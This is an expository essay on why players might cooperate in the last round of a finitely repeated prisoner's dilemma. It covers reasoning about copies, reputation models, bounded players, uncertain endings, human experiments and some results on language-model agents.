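Another objection is that even if a player should choose by the evidence, its move provides no evidence about what its copy will do. Suppose a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers will get cancer more often than other people. But a person who notices the desire, which philosophers call a "tickle", already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds no more. So even an evidential reasoner who feels the tickle can smoke.

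Ellery Eells applied this kind of reasoning to Newcomb's problem in 1982. In Spohn's account of Eells's model, once a person knows the state of mind that will produce their choice, the choice is no longer correlated with the prediction. The same could happen in round 10. A player that feels inclined to defect can infer, before either has moved, that its copy feels the same inclination. If its move then adds no further information about the copy, the copy is equally likely to cooperate whatever the player does, and defecting is better on both theories.

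This objection is stronger after nine rounds than in a single game. A player that has never played before may not know its own inclinations, so it may learn something about its copy from its own first move. By round 10 it has seen both players cooperate nine times. It may be confident that the copy will cooperate again, and may see any defection it makes as a whim the copy won't share.

How much this matters depends on how likely the two players are to choose their last moves by the same final step of reasoning. Suppose they do so with probability *s*, in which case their moves match. Otherwise, the copy cooperates with probability *c*, whatever the player does. Cooperating is then better when 3*s* is more than 1 + (1 − *s*)*c*. If the copy would otherwise defect, *s* has to exceed 1/3. If it would otherwise cooperate, as nine cooperative rounds might suggest, *s* has to exceed 1/2. A cooperative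 history therefore raises the value of *s* needed to justify cooperating.

An evidential reasoner can reply that cooperation in the first nine rounds reveals little about what the players will do in round 10, because both had future payoffs to protect in the earlier rounds. A player inclined to defect may still cooperate after thinking about its copy, and an exact copy in the same situation will change its mind in the same way. While the player is still deliberating, its final move can therefore give it new evidence about the copy.

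This reply works well for exact copies whose choices involve no randomness. The objection still largely applies to near copies, because once a player has taken its known inclinations into account, the remaining variation in its behaviour may be mostly noise that its partner doesn't share.

### When copies have different histories

Chance can also separate exact copies before the last round. Suppose each copy independently makes the opposite of its intended move in 5% of rounds. The copies then make the same move in 90.5% of rounds in which their histories match, and they have about a 41% chance of doing so nine times in a row. Even if each errs in 1% of rounds, about one pair in six will reach round 10 with different histories.

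Once two copies have different histories, knowing that the partner is a copy is no longer enough to predict its move. Suppose both players cooperate for eight rounds and one defects by accident in round 9. In round 10 they run the same procedure on different inputs, because one has just exploited its partner and the other has just been exploited. If the procedure is tit-for-tat, the exploited copy defects and the other cooperates, whereas if it is to cooperate regardless of the past, both cooperate.

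A player could respond by choosing a rule for both positions instead of a move for its own position. The table shows each copy's total over all ten rounds under three such rules.

| Rule for round 10 | Victim's total | Exploiter's total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 27 | 32 | 29.5 |
| Victim defects, exploiter cooperates | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Both defect | 25 | 30 | 27.5 |

Before the accident, when neither copy knows which will err, the rule that both cooperate gives the highest average score. Afterwards, the victim would do better under a rule that lets it defect while the exploiter cooperates. A victim that considers only its present position may therefore abandon a rule it would have chosen at the start.

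The mirror principle does not apply here, because the players are in different situations. Dependency equilibria do not require symmetry, and Spohn and colleagues describe some in which a player who will probably cooperate faces one who will probably defect. But many equilibria are possible, and the concept alone does not determine which one describes two copies after an accident. The clearest test therefore uses pairs in which both players made the same choices in the first nine rounds. If their earlier choices differed, a defection may show only that the player no longer expected its copy to choose as it did.

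### Predictions for different partners

The predictions below assume that both players cooperated in the first nine rounds and that the player knows what kind of partner it has. An unrelated player here means a partner whose move the player regards as independent of its own.

| Type of player | Against a copy | Against a program certain to cooperate | Against an unrelated player |
|---|---|---|---|
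| Self-interested, reasons from correlation | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Self-interested, reasons causally | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Values its partner's points as its own | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Follows tit-for-tat strictly | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The program that is certain to cooperate is a useful comparison because it is the most reliable cooperator of the three partners. A player that only wanted to cooperate with cooperators would treat it at least as well as a copy. A correlation-based player defects against it, because the program cooperates whatever the player does, so defecting earns 5 points instead of 3.

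A player that defects on the program may still be altruistic. If it values its partner's points at half its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 to it and defecting on a cooperator is worth 5, so it defects. If the same player thinks an unrelated partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth 3.5 and defecting 3.25, so it cooperates. An experimenter who used only the program for comparison could mistake this mild altruist for a player that reasons from correlation, so the experiment also needs the unrelated partner.

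The predictions also depend on what the player believes about its partner. A correlation-based player will defect if it mistakes a copy for a stranger, and will cooperate with a stranger that it expects to reason as it does. If an experimenter tells a player only that its partner is "similar", the player may estimate the match probability as above or below 5/7.

To help distinguish correlation-based reasoning from a preference for one's own kind, the experimenter could also pair the player with a copy whose last move is fixed as cooperation, and tell the player this. A player that favours its own kind would still have a reason to cooperate, but a self-interested player that reasons from correlation would defect, because the copy's last move no longer depends on the procedure they share.

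## Reputation as a reason to cooperate late

Backward induction assumes that each player is certain the other is self-interested. In experiments, people often cooperated for a while and earned more than this theory allowed. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) offers an explanation that keeps the assumption of rational self-interest. If one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a committed reciprocator, that can make cooperation worthwhile until late in a long game, though not in the last round.

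### A two-round example

Suppose a self-interested player plays a two-round game with a partner that is a tit-for-tat player with probability *p* and is otherwise self-interested. The player will defect in round 2 whichever type the partner is, and the partner knows this. A self-interested partner therefore gains nothing by cooperating in round 1, so it defects in both rounds.

| Player's plan | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against a self-interested partner | Average |
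|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 7*p* + 1 |
| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4*p* + 2 |
| Cooperate twice | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 6*p* |

Cooperating first and defecting second is better than defecting twice when 7*p* + 1 > 4*p* + 2, or *p* > 1/3. Cooperating in round 2 as well would lower the player's expected score by 1 + *p* points, as in any last round.

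In a longer game, a much smaller doubt is enough to justify cooperating at first. Suppose there are ten rounds and a self-interested partner still defects in all of them. A player that cooperates until its partner first defects, and defects in round 10 regardless, gets 32 points against tit-for-tat and 9 against the defector. Constant defection would get 14 and 10. Starting with cooperation therefore loses 1 point if the partner is self-interested and gains 18 if it plays tit-for-tat, so it is worthwhile when *p*, the probability of tit-for-tat, exceeds 1/19. In a hundred-round game the threshold is 1/199.

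### Why a self-interested partner would pose as a reciprocator

If the player is willing to give its partner a chance, a self-interested partner should not defect at once. Doing so in the ten-round game earns it 5 + 9 = 14 points. If it imitates tit-for-tat for eight rounds and defects in the ninth, it gets 24 + 5 + 1 = 30. (It stops in round 9 because it expects the player to defect in round 10 anyway.)

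Real reciprocators and partners posing as them both cooperate in the early rounds, so the player can't tell from early cooperation which kind it has. Even if the player is almost sure that its partner is posing, it can still do well by cooperating, since a poser behaves like a real reciprocator until near the end.

Players can alternate between defection and cooperation in the last few rounds, as a three-round game shows. If *p* is above 1/3, a self-interested partner cooperates in round 1 so that it can exploit the player in round 2. The player can foresee this and may prefer to exploit the partner first. Defecting in round 1 gains the player 2 points immediately but loses it 3 points in round 2 if the partner plays tit-for-tat. The player therefore cooperates in round 1 only if *p* is above 2/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it defects in round 1, cooperates in round 2 so that a tit-for-tat partner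 will cooperate again, and defects in round 3.

### Long games

Kreps and colleagues prove that defection is confined to a limited number of rounds, however long the game is, but they do not fully describe how a long game ends. They assume that players choose their best move at every point, given what they have inferred from earlier moves.

If the partner ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, the player learns that it is self-interested, and both defect from then on. A self-interested partner that stops imitating tit-for-tat therefore gains at most 4 points over constant mutual defection. The gain from continuing to imitate it grows with the number of rounds left, because the player can always cooperate until its partner defects, which earns the player more on average the longer the game has to run, and a partner that plays tit-for-tat never finishes more than 5 points behind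 the player. With enough rounds left, a self-interested partner therefore imitates tit-for-tat with certainty. For the payoffs used here, their formula shows that more than 6/*p* + 2 rounds is enough, which means more than 62 rounds when *p* is 0.1.

The player has little reason to defect during this period either. Against tit-for-tat, a player that defects once and then returns to cooperation loses a point, and one that keeps defecting loses 2 points in each further round. These losses limit how often the player can defect, and the limit depends on *p* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for one and no worse for the other, neither defects while more than 63 rounds remain. They would then cooperate for at least the first 937 rounds of a 1,000-round game and the first 9,937 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

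The period of defection may be much shorter than the formula given by Kreps and colleagues allows. In one of their examples, the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat and the player should defect only in the last round, although the formula allows defection in the last ten.

Cooperation can survive until near the end even if the player knows that its partner is self-interested, provided the partner isn't sure that the player knows. The partner will still pose as a reciprocator, and the player will pretend to be fooled because it benefits from the cooperation. Further layers of uncertainty work in the same way, so this can happen whenever the partner's self-interest is not common knowledge.

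In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. This belief can also support cooperation until the last few rounds, but only if both players hold it, and constant defection is also a possible equilibrium. A player that does prefer mutual cooperation may cooperate even in the last round if it expects its partner to do the same. Its preferences explain that choice, since it has no reputation left to protect.

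### What reputation predicts for the last round

If most players are self-interested and are posing as reciprocators, cooperation should stay high until late in the game and then fall sharply. Only the committed reciprocators should still cooperate in the last round. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later tested the model on human players.

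Cooperation can fall in stages. In the ten-round example, the partner posing as a reciprocator defected in round 9 and the player defected in round 10. Reporting only an average for the last few rounds could therefore hide the difference between a player that stops cooperating at the end and one that never stops. Cooperation in round 9 is also poor evidence of correlation-based reasoning, because a self-interested player has an ordinary reason to cooperate then if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its partner is a reciprocator.

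Players that know they are exact copies of each other are a partial exception. If one knows that it is self-interested, it also knows that its partner is. If this is common knowledge, neither can gain by posing as a reciprocator, and the reputation model predicts defection from round 1. Cooperation in round 9 would then be harder to explain by reputation. But players can draw this inference only if they know their own motives, and a language model may be unable to predict what it will do in round 10.

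### Reputation that outlasts the game

A player may have a reputation to protect even in round 10 if someone outside the game will learn what it did. Suppose it might play another ten-round game with a new partner who has seen its record, and that a clean record would earn it 30 points there instead of 10. Defecting on a cooperator in round 10 gains 2 points now but would lose 20 in the second game, so a self-interested player should cooperate if the chance of a second game is above one in ten. Round 10 is then not a last round in the sense the test requires, because the player's choice can still affect its later payoffs.

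According to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this kind of reputation can support cooperation only if players can see enough of one another's past behaviour and are likely to play again, possibly with other partners. Even then, the support may be weak. *CoopEval* found that language models cooperated far less when they met new partners each round than when they kept the same one.

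In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can gossip. They began with a donation game, in which one agent can give up some payoff to give another a larger benefit, and no two agents meet more than once. They proved by backward induction that if the number of rounds is known, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is that nobody ever donates, even if everyone sees every move. Their proof assumes that everyone is self-interested, which rules out the doubt that Kreps and colleagues introduced. If the game has no end, public gossip can sustain donations if agents care enough about the future.

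They then tested groups of language-model agents on both this game and a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 4 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers told some groups that the game would last exactly ten rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely, but stopped both after ten. In the gossip condition, each agent posted a public message about its partner's move. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, averaged over the whole game.

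| Model | Known end, no gossip | Known end, gossip | No end, no gossip | No end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 23 | 84 | 91 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

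Every meeting in these games was the last between the two agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode still cooperated every time when later partners could read gossip about its behaviour and the game had no announced end. It almost never cooperated when the game had a known end for the whole group, with or without gossip. An experimenter who looked only at the pair would see constant cooperation in a final meeting and might wrongly rule out reciprocity.

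In the endless donation game, Zhu and colleagues also varied how much weight the agents should give to future payoffs. When a donation takes 1 point from the giver and adds 5 to the recipient, gossip can sustain cooperation in their theory if a point in the next round is worth at least 0.2 of a point now. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode never cooperated when the weight was 0.1, but cooperated 80% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.99. GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost every time at all three weights, so concern for its reputation is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

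In games with a known end, some of the defection may reflect the standard prompts, which advised agents to use backward induction. The researchers tested agents without this advice only in endless games. GPT-4o Mini's 84% cooperation rate does not show that it cooperated in round 10, because an agent that cooperated in the first nine rounds and defected in the tenth would have a rate of 90%.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, measure concern for reputation more simply. They give language models a single-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In one condition they tell the model that future opponents will see its choice, and in the other that the choice is anonymous and leaves no record. The difference in cooperation between the two conditions measures the effect of being observed. An experimenter could give the same two messages before round 10 of a longer game. Cooperation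 that depended on reputation should fall in the anonymous condition if the player believes the message. Correlation with a copy would still give the player a reason to cooperate.

### Players who settle for nearly the best result

The economist Roy Radner examined another route to late cooperation in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, a paper about firms that agree to keep prices high. He assumed that each firm is satisfied with a profit close to its best possible one. A cartel can then last for any given length of time if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms.

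Whether a player that ignores small gains can cooperate in the last round depends on when it judges the gain. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) applies Radner's idea to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players value later points less than earlier ones. If a point loses 5% of its value with each round of delay, the extra 2 points from defecting on a cooperator in the last round of a hundred-round game are worth only about 0.012 of a point at the start. A player that ignores gains this small could plan to cooperate in all 100 rounds.

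When round 100 arrives, however, defecting gains a player the full 2 points. Players who reconsider then and are unwilling to give up even 1 point will defect. Mailath and colleagues show that constant defection is then the only equilibrium, because the usual unravelling follows. They also mention another of Radner's definitions, which averages a player's gain over all the remaining rounds. A gain of 2 points averages only 0.1 a round when twenty rounds remain, but 2 points when one remains. This definition can allow cooperation until near the end, but not in the last round.

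Raising the stakes could help distinguish this kind of player from one that reasons from correlation. If an experimenter multiplies all the payoffs in round 10 by 100, a player that used to give up a gain of 2 points by cooperating now has to give up 200. For a player that reasons from correlation, cooperation is still better whenever the chance of a matching move exceeds 5/7, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change that threshold.

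### Players who cannot count to the end

Abraham Neyman argued in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that players with limited strategies can rationally cooperate even if they care only about their own points. He modelled them as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

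A machine needs ten states to cooperate with a steady cooperator for nine rounds and then defect in the tenth, because it has to distinguish each round from the others. A machine with nine or fewer states that has cooperated with such a partner for nine rounds must return in round 10 to a state it has already used, so it cooperates again. Limited memory can therefore produce cooperation in the last round, whether or not the partner is a copy.

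Neyman's theorem also covers machines with enough states to count to the last round. In his survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, he explains that even if the number of states is as large as a fixed power of the number of rounds, such as its square or cube, a long enough game still has an equilibrium with average payoffs close to those of full cooperation. The equilibrium strategies make the players follow intricate sequences of moves, which leaves too few spare states for counting. If the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, constant defection is again the only equilibrium outcome.

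The theorem concerns average payoffs, so it does not establish that these larger machines cooperate in the last round. In a thousand-round game, mutual defection in the last round lowers each player's average by only 0.002 points. An experimenter can remove the need to count by stating the round number before every move, so that even a player with no memory of earlier rounds knows when it has reached the last one.

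## Endings that are uncertain or not believed

A player that knows it is in round 10 may still suspect that an eleventh will follow, and ordinary reciprocity can then lead it to cooperate. How strong the suspicion must be depends on the value of future cooperation, which is easiest to calculate for a game with no fixed end.

### How likely the next round must be

Suppose the game continues after every round with probability *d*, and the partner plays grim trigger. A player that always cooperates earns an average total of 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A player that always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *d* gives 3 and 5 − 4*d*, so always cooperating does at least as well when *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2.

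Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit because it goes back to cooperating after its partner does. A player can defect, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then defect again. This pattern earns 5 points every second round and nothing in between, for an average total of 5/(1 − *d*²). Steady cooperation does at least as well only if 3(1 + *d*) is at least 5, so *d* must be at least 2/3.

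The table shows the average totals when *d* is 0.6, which is enough against grim trigger but not against tit-for-tat.

| Player's plan | Against grim trigger | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5.6 | 7.8 |

A player that values later points less than present ones needs a higher continuation probability to make cooperation worthwhile. If a point in the next round is worth 0.8 of a point now, a 60% chance of another round counts as only 48%, and cooperation is no longer the better choice, even against grim trigger. Even a high continuation probability doesn't guarantee cooperation because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, constant defection by both players is still an equilibrium.

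At the other extreme, if *d* is below 1/5, nothing the partner does later can make up for the points a player loses by cooperating. The player expects less than a quarter of a round to follow, and its partner's behaviour can make a difference of at most 4 points in a round, so cooperating gains it less than 1 point later and loses it at least 1 point now. An experimenter could therefore test for correlation-based reasoning without a known last round, by telling players that each round has a 10% chance of being followed by another. Self-interested reciprocators should defect from the start, while a player that reasons from correlation should still cooperate with a close enough copy.

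But players would have to believe the stated probability. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play games with a stated continuation probability against robots that the players knew used grim trigger. Some people cooperated at first and then defected, perhaps because they thought the end was near. With a constant probability, the future looks the same after every round of mutual cooperation, so a self-interested player who found cooperation worthwhile in round 1 has no new reason to defect in round 6.

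### When a player doubts the announcement

Suppose an experimenter announces that round 10 is the last, but the player gives probability *q* to one more round. The partner has cooperated so far and copies the player's previous move. Cooperating in round 10 earns the player 2 points less than defecting. If there is an eleventh round, the player will treat it as the last and defect, which earns 5 points if it cooperated in round 10 and 1 point if it did not. Cooperating in round 10 therefore adds an expected 4*q* points later, so it is the better choice when *q* exceeds 1/2.

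A player that suspects a whole further game may need more doubt or much less, depending on how the partner retaliates.

| What may follow round 10 | Later gain from cooperating now | Cooperation pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One round, with either partner | 4 | 1/2 |
| Ten rounds, tit-for-tat partner | 3 | 2/3 |
| Ten rounds, grim-trigger partner | 22 | 1/11 |

If there are ten more rounds, a player that has defected against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by accepting 0 points in one round, so the defection lowers its later total by only 3 points. Against grim trigger, the same defection lowers that total from 32 points to 10, so believing there is a one-in-ten chance that the game will start again is enough to justify cooperating.

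Last-round cooperation is therefore informative only if the player believes the announcement. Comparing different partners may not solve the problem, because a player may trust a copy to reciprocate more than it trusts a stranger. Suppose *q* is 0.7, the player expects every partner to cooperate in round 10, and it thinks a copy will reciprocate with probability 0.9 and a stranger with probability 0.6. Cooperating with the copy gives up 2 points now for an expected gain of 4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.52 points later. With the stranger, the expected gain is only 1.68 points, less than the 2 given up. Cooperating with a program that is certain to cooperate gains nothing, because the program would cooperate in round 11 anyway. The player therefore cooperates only with the copy, as a player that reasons from correlation would.

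Pairing the player with a copy whose move in round 10 is fixed as cooperation would distinguish doubt that the game ends there from correlation-based reasoning. A player that doubts the ending would still have a reason to cooperate, since the copy could respond in round 11, but a player that reasons from correlation would not.

Changing the payoffs would help too. If the experimenter triples all the payoffs in round 10 and says that any other round would have the usual ones, cooperating costs 6 points and can gain at most 4 in a single extra round. Even a player that was certain of an eleventh round should then defect. The 5/7 threshold for cooperating with a copy does not change. (A longer game against grim trigger could still repay the 6 points, so the multiplier would have to be larger to rule that out.)

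### A known limit and an unknown end

Many games have an uncertain end but cannot go on forever. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1983 that backward induction doesn't require players to know exactly when the game will end, as long as an upper bound on its length is common knowledge. John Carroll gave the argument a more mathematical form in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987).

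Suppose a game continues with probability 0.9 after each round but always stops after round 100. Both players would defect in round 100 if they reached it, so the 90% chance of getting there gives them no reason to cooperate in round 99. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1, even though the players have only about one chance in 34,000 of reaching round 100. This argument requires the same strong assumptions about what the players believe about each other as it does in a game of fixed length.

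Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that Carroll's conclusion depends on how he models such games. If a game has an upper bound and the players know the chance of continuing after each round, they can work out the last possible round, which is the first one after which that chance is zero. The game may end sooner by chance, but knowing the last possible round is enough for the induction. Becker and Cudd instead proposed a probabilistic model in which a game need not have a last possible round.

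Removing the bound on the number of rounds does not always prevent backward induction, as Becker and Cudd also pointed out. The induction can still start if players know the continuation probabilities and those probabilities eventually stay low enough. For example, suppose the chance of continuing after round *n* is 0.95 to the power *n*. It never reaches zero, but from round 32 it is always below 1/5, so self-interested players defect from then on, and backward induction can extend defection to round 1. With a constant probability of 0.95, there is no round from which the induction can start.

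Outside experiments, players rarely know enough to use either argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper, Jones, who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years, so he and a customer, Smith, can be sure that they will never complete 10¹² transactions. If they also knew the probability of continuing after each transaction, they would know which one was the last possible. Without a bound, they would need to calculate when further dealings become too unlikely to matter, and each would need to expect the other to have done the same.

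So remote a bound also creates a problem for backward induction, which depends on what Smith and Jones would believe if they reached it. After making a sale every second for nearly 32,000 years, they would have better reason to doubt their assumptions about human lifespans than to conclude that the next sale must be their last. The induction works only if they keep believing in the bound despite events that would normally refute it. An experimenter's announced limit avoids this problem because players can reach round 100 without learning anything that casts doubt on the limit.

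### When the players know different things

Neyman studied finite automata that can't count to the last round, and also players whose only limitation is slight uncertainty about the number of rounds. *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) proves that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of that number is enough to make cooperation possible. The players always know the number of rounds, *T*, to within a fixed margin, and with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, know that they know it, and so on, through a number of layers proportional to ε*T*. If ε is 0.01 and the game has 1,000 rounds, that is about ten layers, while unravelling to round 1 requires 999 layers.

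An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, needs a margin of only one round either way, but it uses the weaker standard of Nash equilibrium. Both results show that a cooperative equilibrium exists when the players' uncertainty has the right structure, but not that players will choose it or that they will cooperate in a round they know is the last.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) uses a simpler form of uncertainty. Each player privately knows when it will have to leave, and the game ends when the first player leaves. If the two deadlines are independent, a player with two rounds left thinks its partner probably has longer and so still expects cooperation to continue. The player therefore cooperates in the second-to-last round to maintain that expectation. With the payoffs used here, this gives up 2 points and gains 4 if the partner is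 still willing to cooperate in the last round, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that exceeds 1/2, the same threshold as for a doubted announcement.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when the deadlines are likely to coincide. If a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 3, Salmi's simple trigger strategies fail to sustain cooperation once there is at least a one-half chance that a common event sets both deadlines. Other strategies can still sustain it as long as that chance is below 1. Under these strategies, the players cooperate for a long time and then start choosing at random as their deadlines approach. In long games, their average payoffs are close to those of full cooperation.

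In all of these cases, a player defects when its own deadline arrives. When the deadlines are independent, its partner usually doesn't know that the game is about to end, and cooperates. An experimenter who recorded only the final moves would count this as last-round cooperation, even though the cooperating player didn't know it was the last round.

*Time to Defect* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2007) tested a related arrangement on people. Each player received a signal of the game's length, and the larger of the two signals was correct. Players thought it equally likely that their partner's signal was higher or lower than their own by a fixed number of rounds. Many cooperated beyond the round their own signal indicated. Self-interest could explain this as well as generosity, since a player who reached that round could still think there was an even chance of more. With the payoffs used here,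 if five more rounds were possible and the partner played grim trigger, any chance above one in six would be enough to make cooperating the better choice.

### What an experimenter has to fix

An experimenter has to tell the players how many rounds there are, which round they are in, what their partner knows, and whether anything carries over to another game. Leaving out any of these can lead players to cooperate in a way that looks like reasoning about a copy.

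If the instructions don't give the number of rounds, players can't tell which round is last, so reciprocity can explain why they cooperate in it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that compared language models' play with the prediction for a known number of rounds, although the prompts never gave the number.

If the rounds aren't numbered, two copies given the same history may miscount in the same way and both cooperate in round 10, which would look as if each had relied on the other to cooperate. Even clearly labelling the final round may not change how a model plays. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the largest model tested responded to whether a game had a known end, but mostly kept contributing its usual amount when told it was in the final round.

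What the partner knows about the ending matters to a self-interested player in round 9, but not in round 10. A player that thinks its partner doesn't know the end is near may cooperate in round 9 in order to exploit it in round 10. If cooperation doesn't unravel, this belief may therefore be the only reason, even though correlation-based reasoning between copies would produce the same result. Doubt about what the partner knows can also hide correlation-based reasoning, because a player that is unsure whether its copy knows which round is last has less reason to expect a matching move.

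*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tells each model in its prompt that its opponent knows the same rules, payoffs and continuation probability. It doesn't tell the model that the opponent knows the model knows them too. An experimenter could add this by telling both players that they have received identical instructions, including that sentence. Players may also care whether their partner, like them, doesn't know how long the game will last. When Bruttel and others let people choose not to learn the length of a game, pairs who didn't know it avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end. But their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, especially if they didn't know that their partner had also chosen not to learn the length.

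The last round of a game isn't the end of the interaction if the same players will meet again and remember it. If two players play five ten-round games and remember them all, only the tenth round of the fifth game is a last round, and only if they know there will be no sixth game. An experimenter might also pair a model with the same copy in every game but with a new stranger each time. The model would then have an extra reason to cooperate with the copy in round 10, because the copy could reciprocate in the next game. The experimenter should therefore change partners equally often in both conditions.

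Players may still disbelieve clear instructions. Earlier games that ended when announced can help players believe the next announced ending, provided they never meet the same partner twice. The experimenter can also ask a player how likely it thought another round was, ideally after its last move but before it learns the result, so that the question doesn't affect the choice. If the player sincerely answers 5%, its doubt is too small to justify cooperating in any of the three cases in the table above.

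## How people play the last round

In laboratory experiments, people almost always play against strangers, so their last rounds show how often players cooperate when neither is a copy of the other. Last-round cooperation rates vary widely between experiments, but people who have played the same repeated game many times rarely cooperate in the last round.

### How much cooperation is left at the end

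Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants. In each experiment, people played a game of known length several times, changing partners between games. The data covered eleven combinations of payoffs and length. Across these combinations, between 10% and 37% of people cooperated in the last round of their first game. By their final game, the rate was 12% or less in nine of the eleven combinations.

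The two exceptions, at 23% and 27%, were the combinations in which people gained least by defecting on a cooperator. The 23% comes from Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), in which the same 30 people played eight-round games with four sets of payoffs. In the final game with each set, seven people cooperated in the last round when the temptation to defect was lowest, and one person did with each of the other three sets. We can't infer from this why they cooperated, because a lower temptation makes both kindness and correlation-based cooperation more likely.

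Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, which all had the same payoffs and were either all four rounds long or all eight. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the high-temptation games, defecting on a cooperator paid 87 and left the cooperator with 5. In the low-temptation games, these payoffs were 63 and 22. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated.

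| Type of game | Round 1, games 1–15 | Round 1, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temptation, 4 rounds | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| High temptation, 8 rounds | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Low temptation, 4 rounds | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Low temptation, 8 rounds | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

In the later low-temptation games with eight rounds, 88% of students cooperated in the first round and 3% in the last. Self-interested reciprocity predicts this pattern, in which most students cooperated only while their partner could still respond.

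But the last-round figures include students whose partner had already defected, which gave them another reason to defect. The cooperation rate among pairs that had cooperated in every earlier round could be much higher. Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-strategic Cooperation*, addressed this by asking people for two moves, one for if the current round was the last and one for if it wasn't. They found that the most common motive for cooperation was strategic, meaning that people cooperated for the sake of later rounds.

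### Learning to defect first

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students play 25 ten-round games for money. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their moves by intercom and wrote down their reasons. In the last five games, 96% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, once either player defected, both defected until the end.

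The students learned to cooperate before they learned to defect at the end. Between the 13th and 25th games, the average round in which they intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 to 7.4 (counting students who never intended to defect as choosing round 11). Selten and Stoecker explain the change with a simple learning rule. A student whose partner defected first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game, while a student who defected first may wait one round longer. Defection can spread to earlier rounds this way without anyone reasoning by backward induction. Three of the 35 students still planned to cooperate in every round, and their notes show that they did so on principle.

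Andreoni and Miller seemed to find the opposite. Among their players, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the twentieth. Embrey and colleagues explain the conflict by separating learning to use a threshold strategy from learning to defect earlier. A threshold strategy means cooperating until a chosen round, unless someone defects sooner, and defecting from then on. Inexperienced players often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection, but most adopt a threshold strategy over time. In Andreoni and Miller's data, play consistent with such a strategy rose from 29% in the first game to 79% in the last. This change removes many early defections, so the average first defection comes later even if the players' chosen rounds are moving earlier.

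The unravelling is visible among pairs that both cooperated in round 1. In the eight-round games with low temptation, the most common round for their cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. To project this trend, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation was still falling but could stay above 80% for a long time, while last-round cooperation fell to about 1%.

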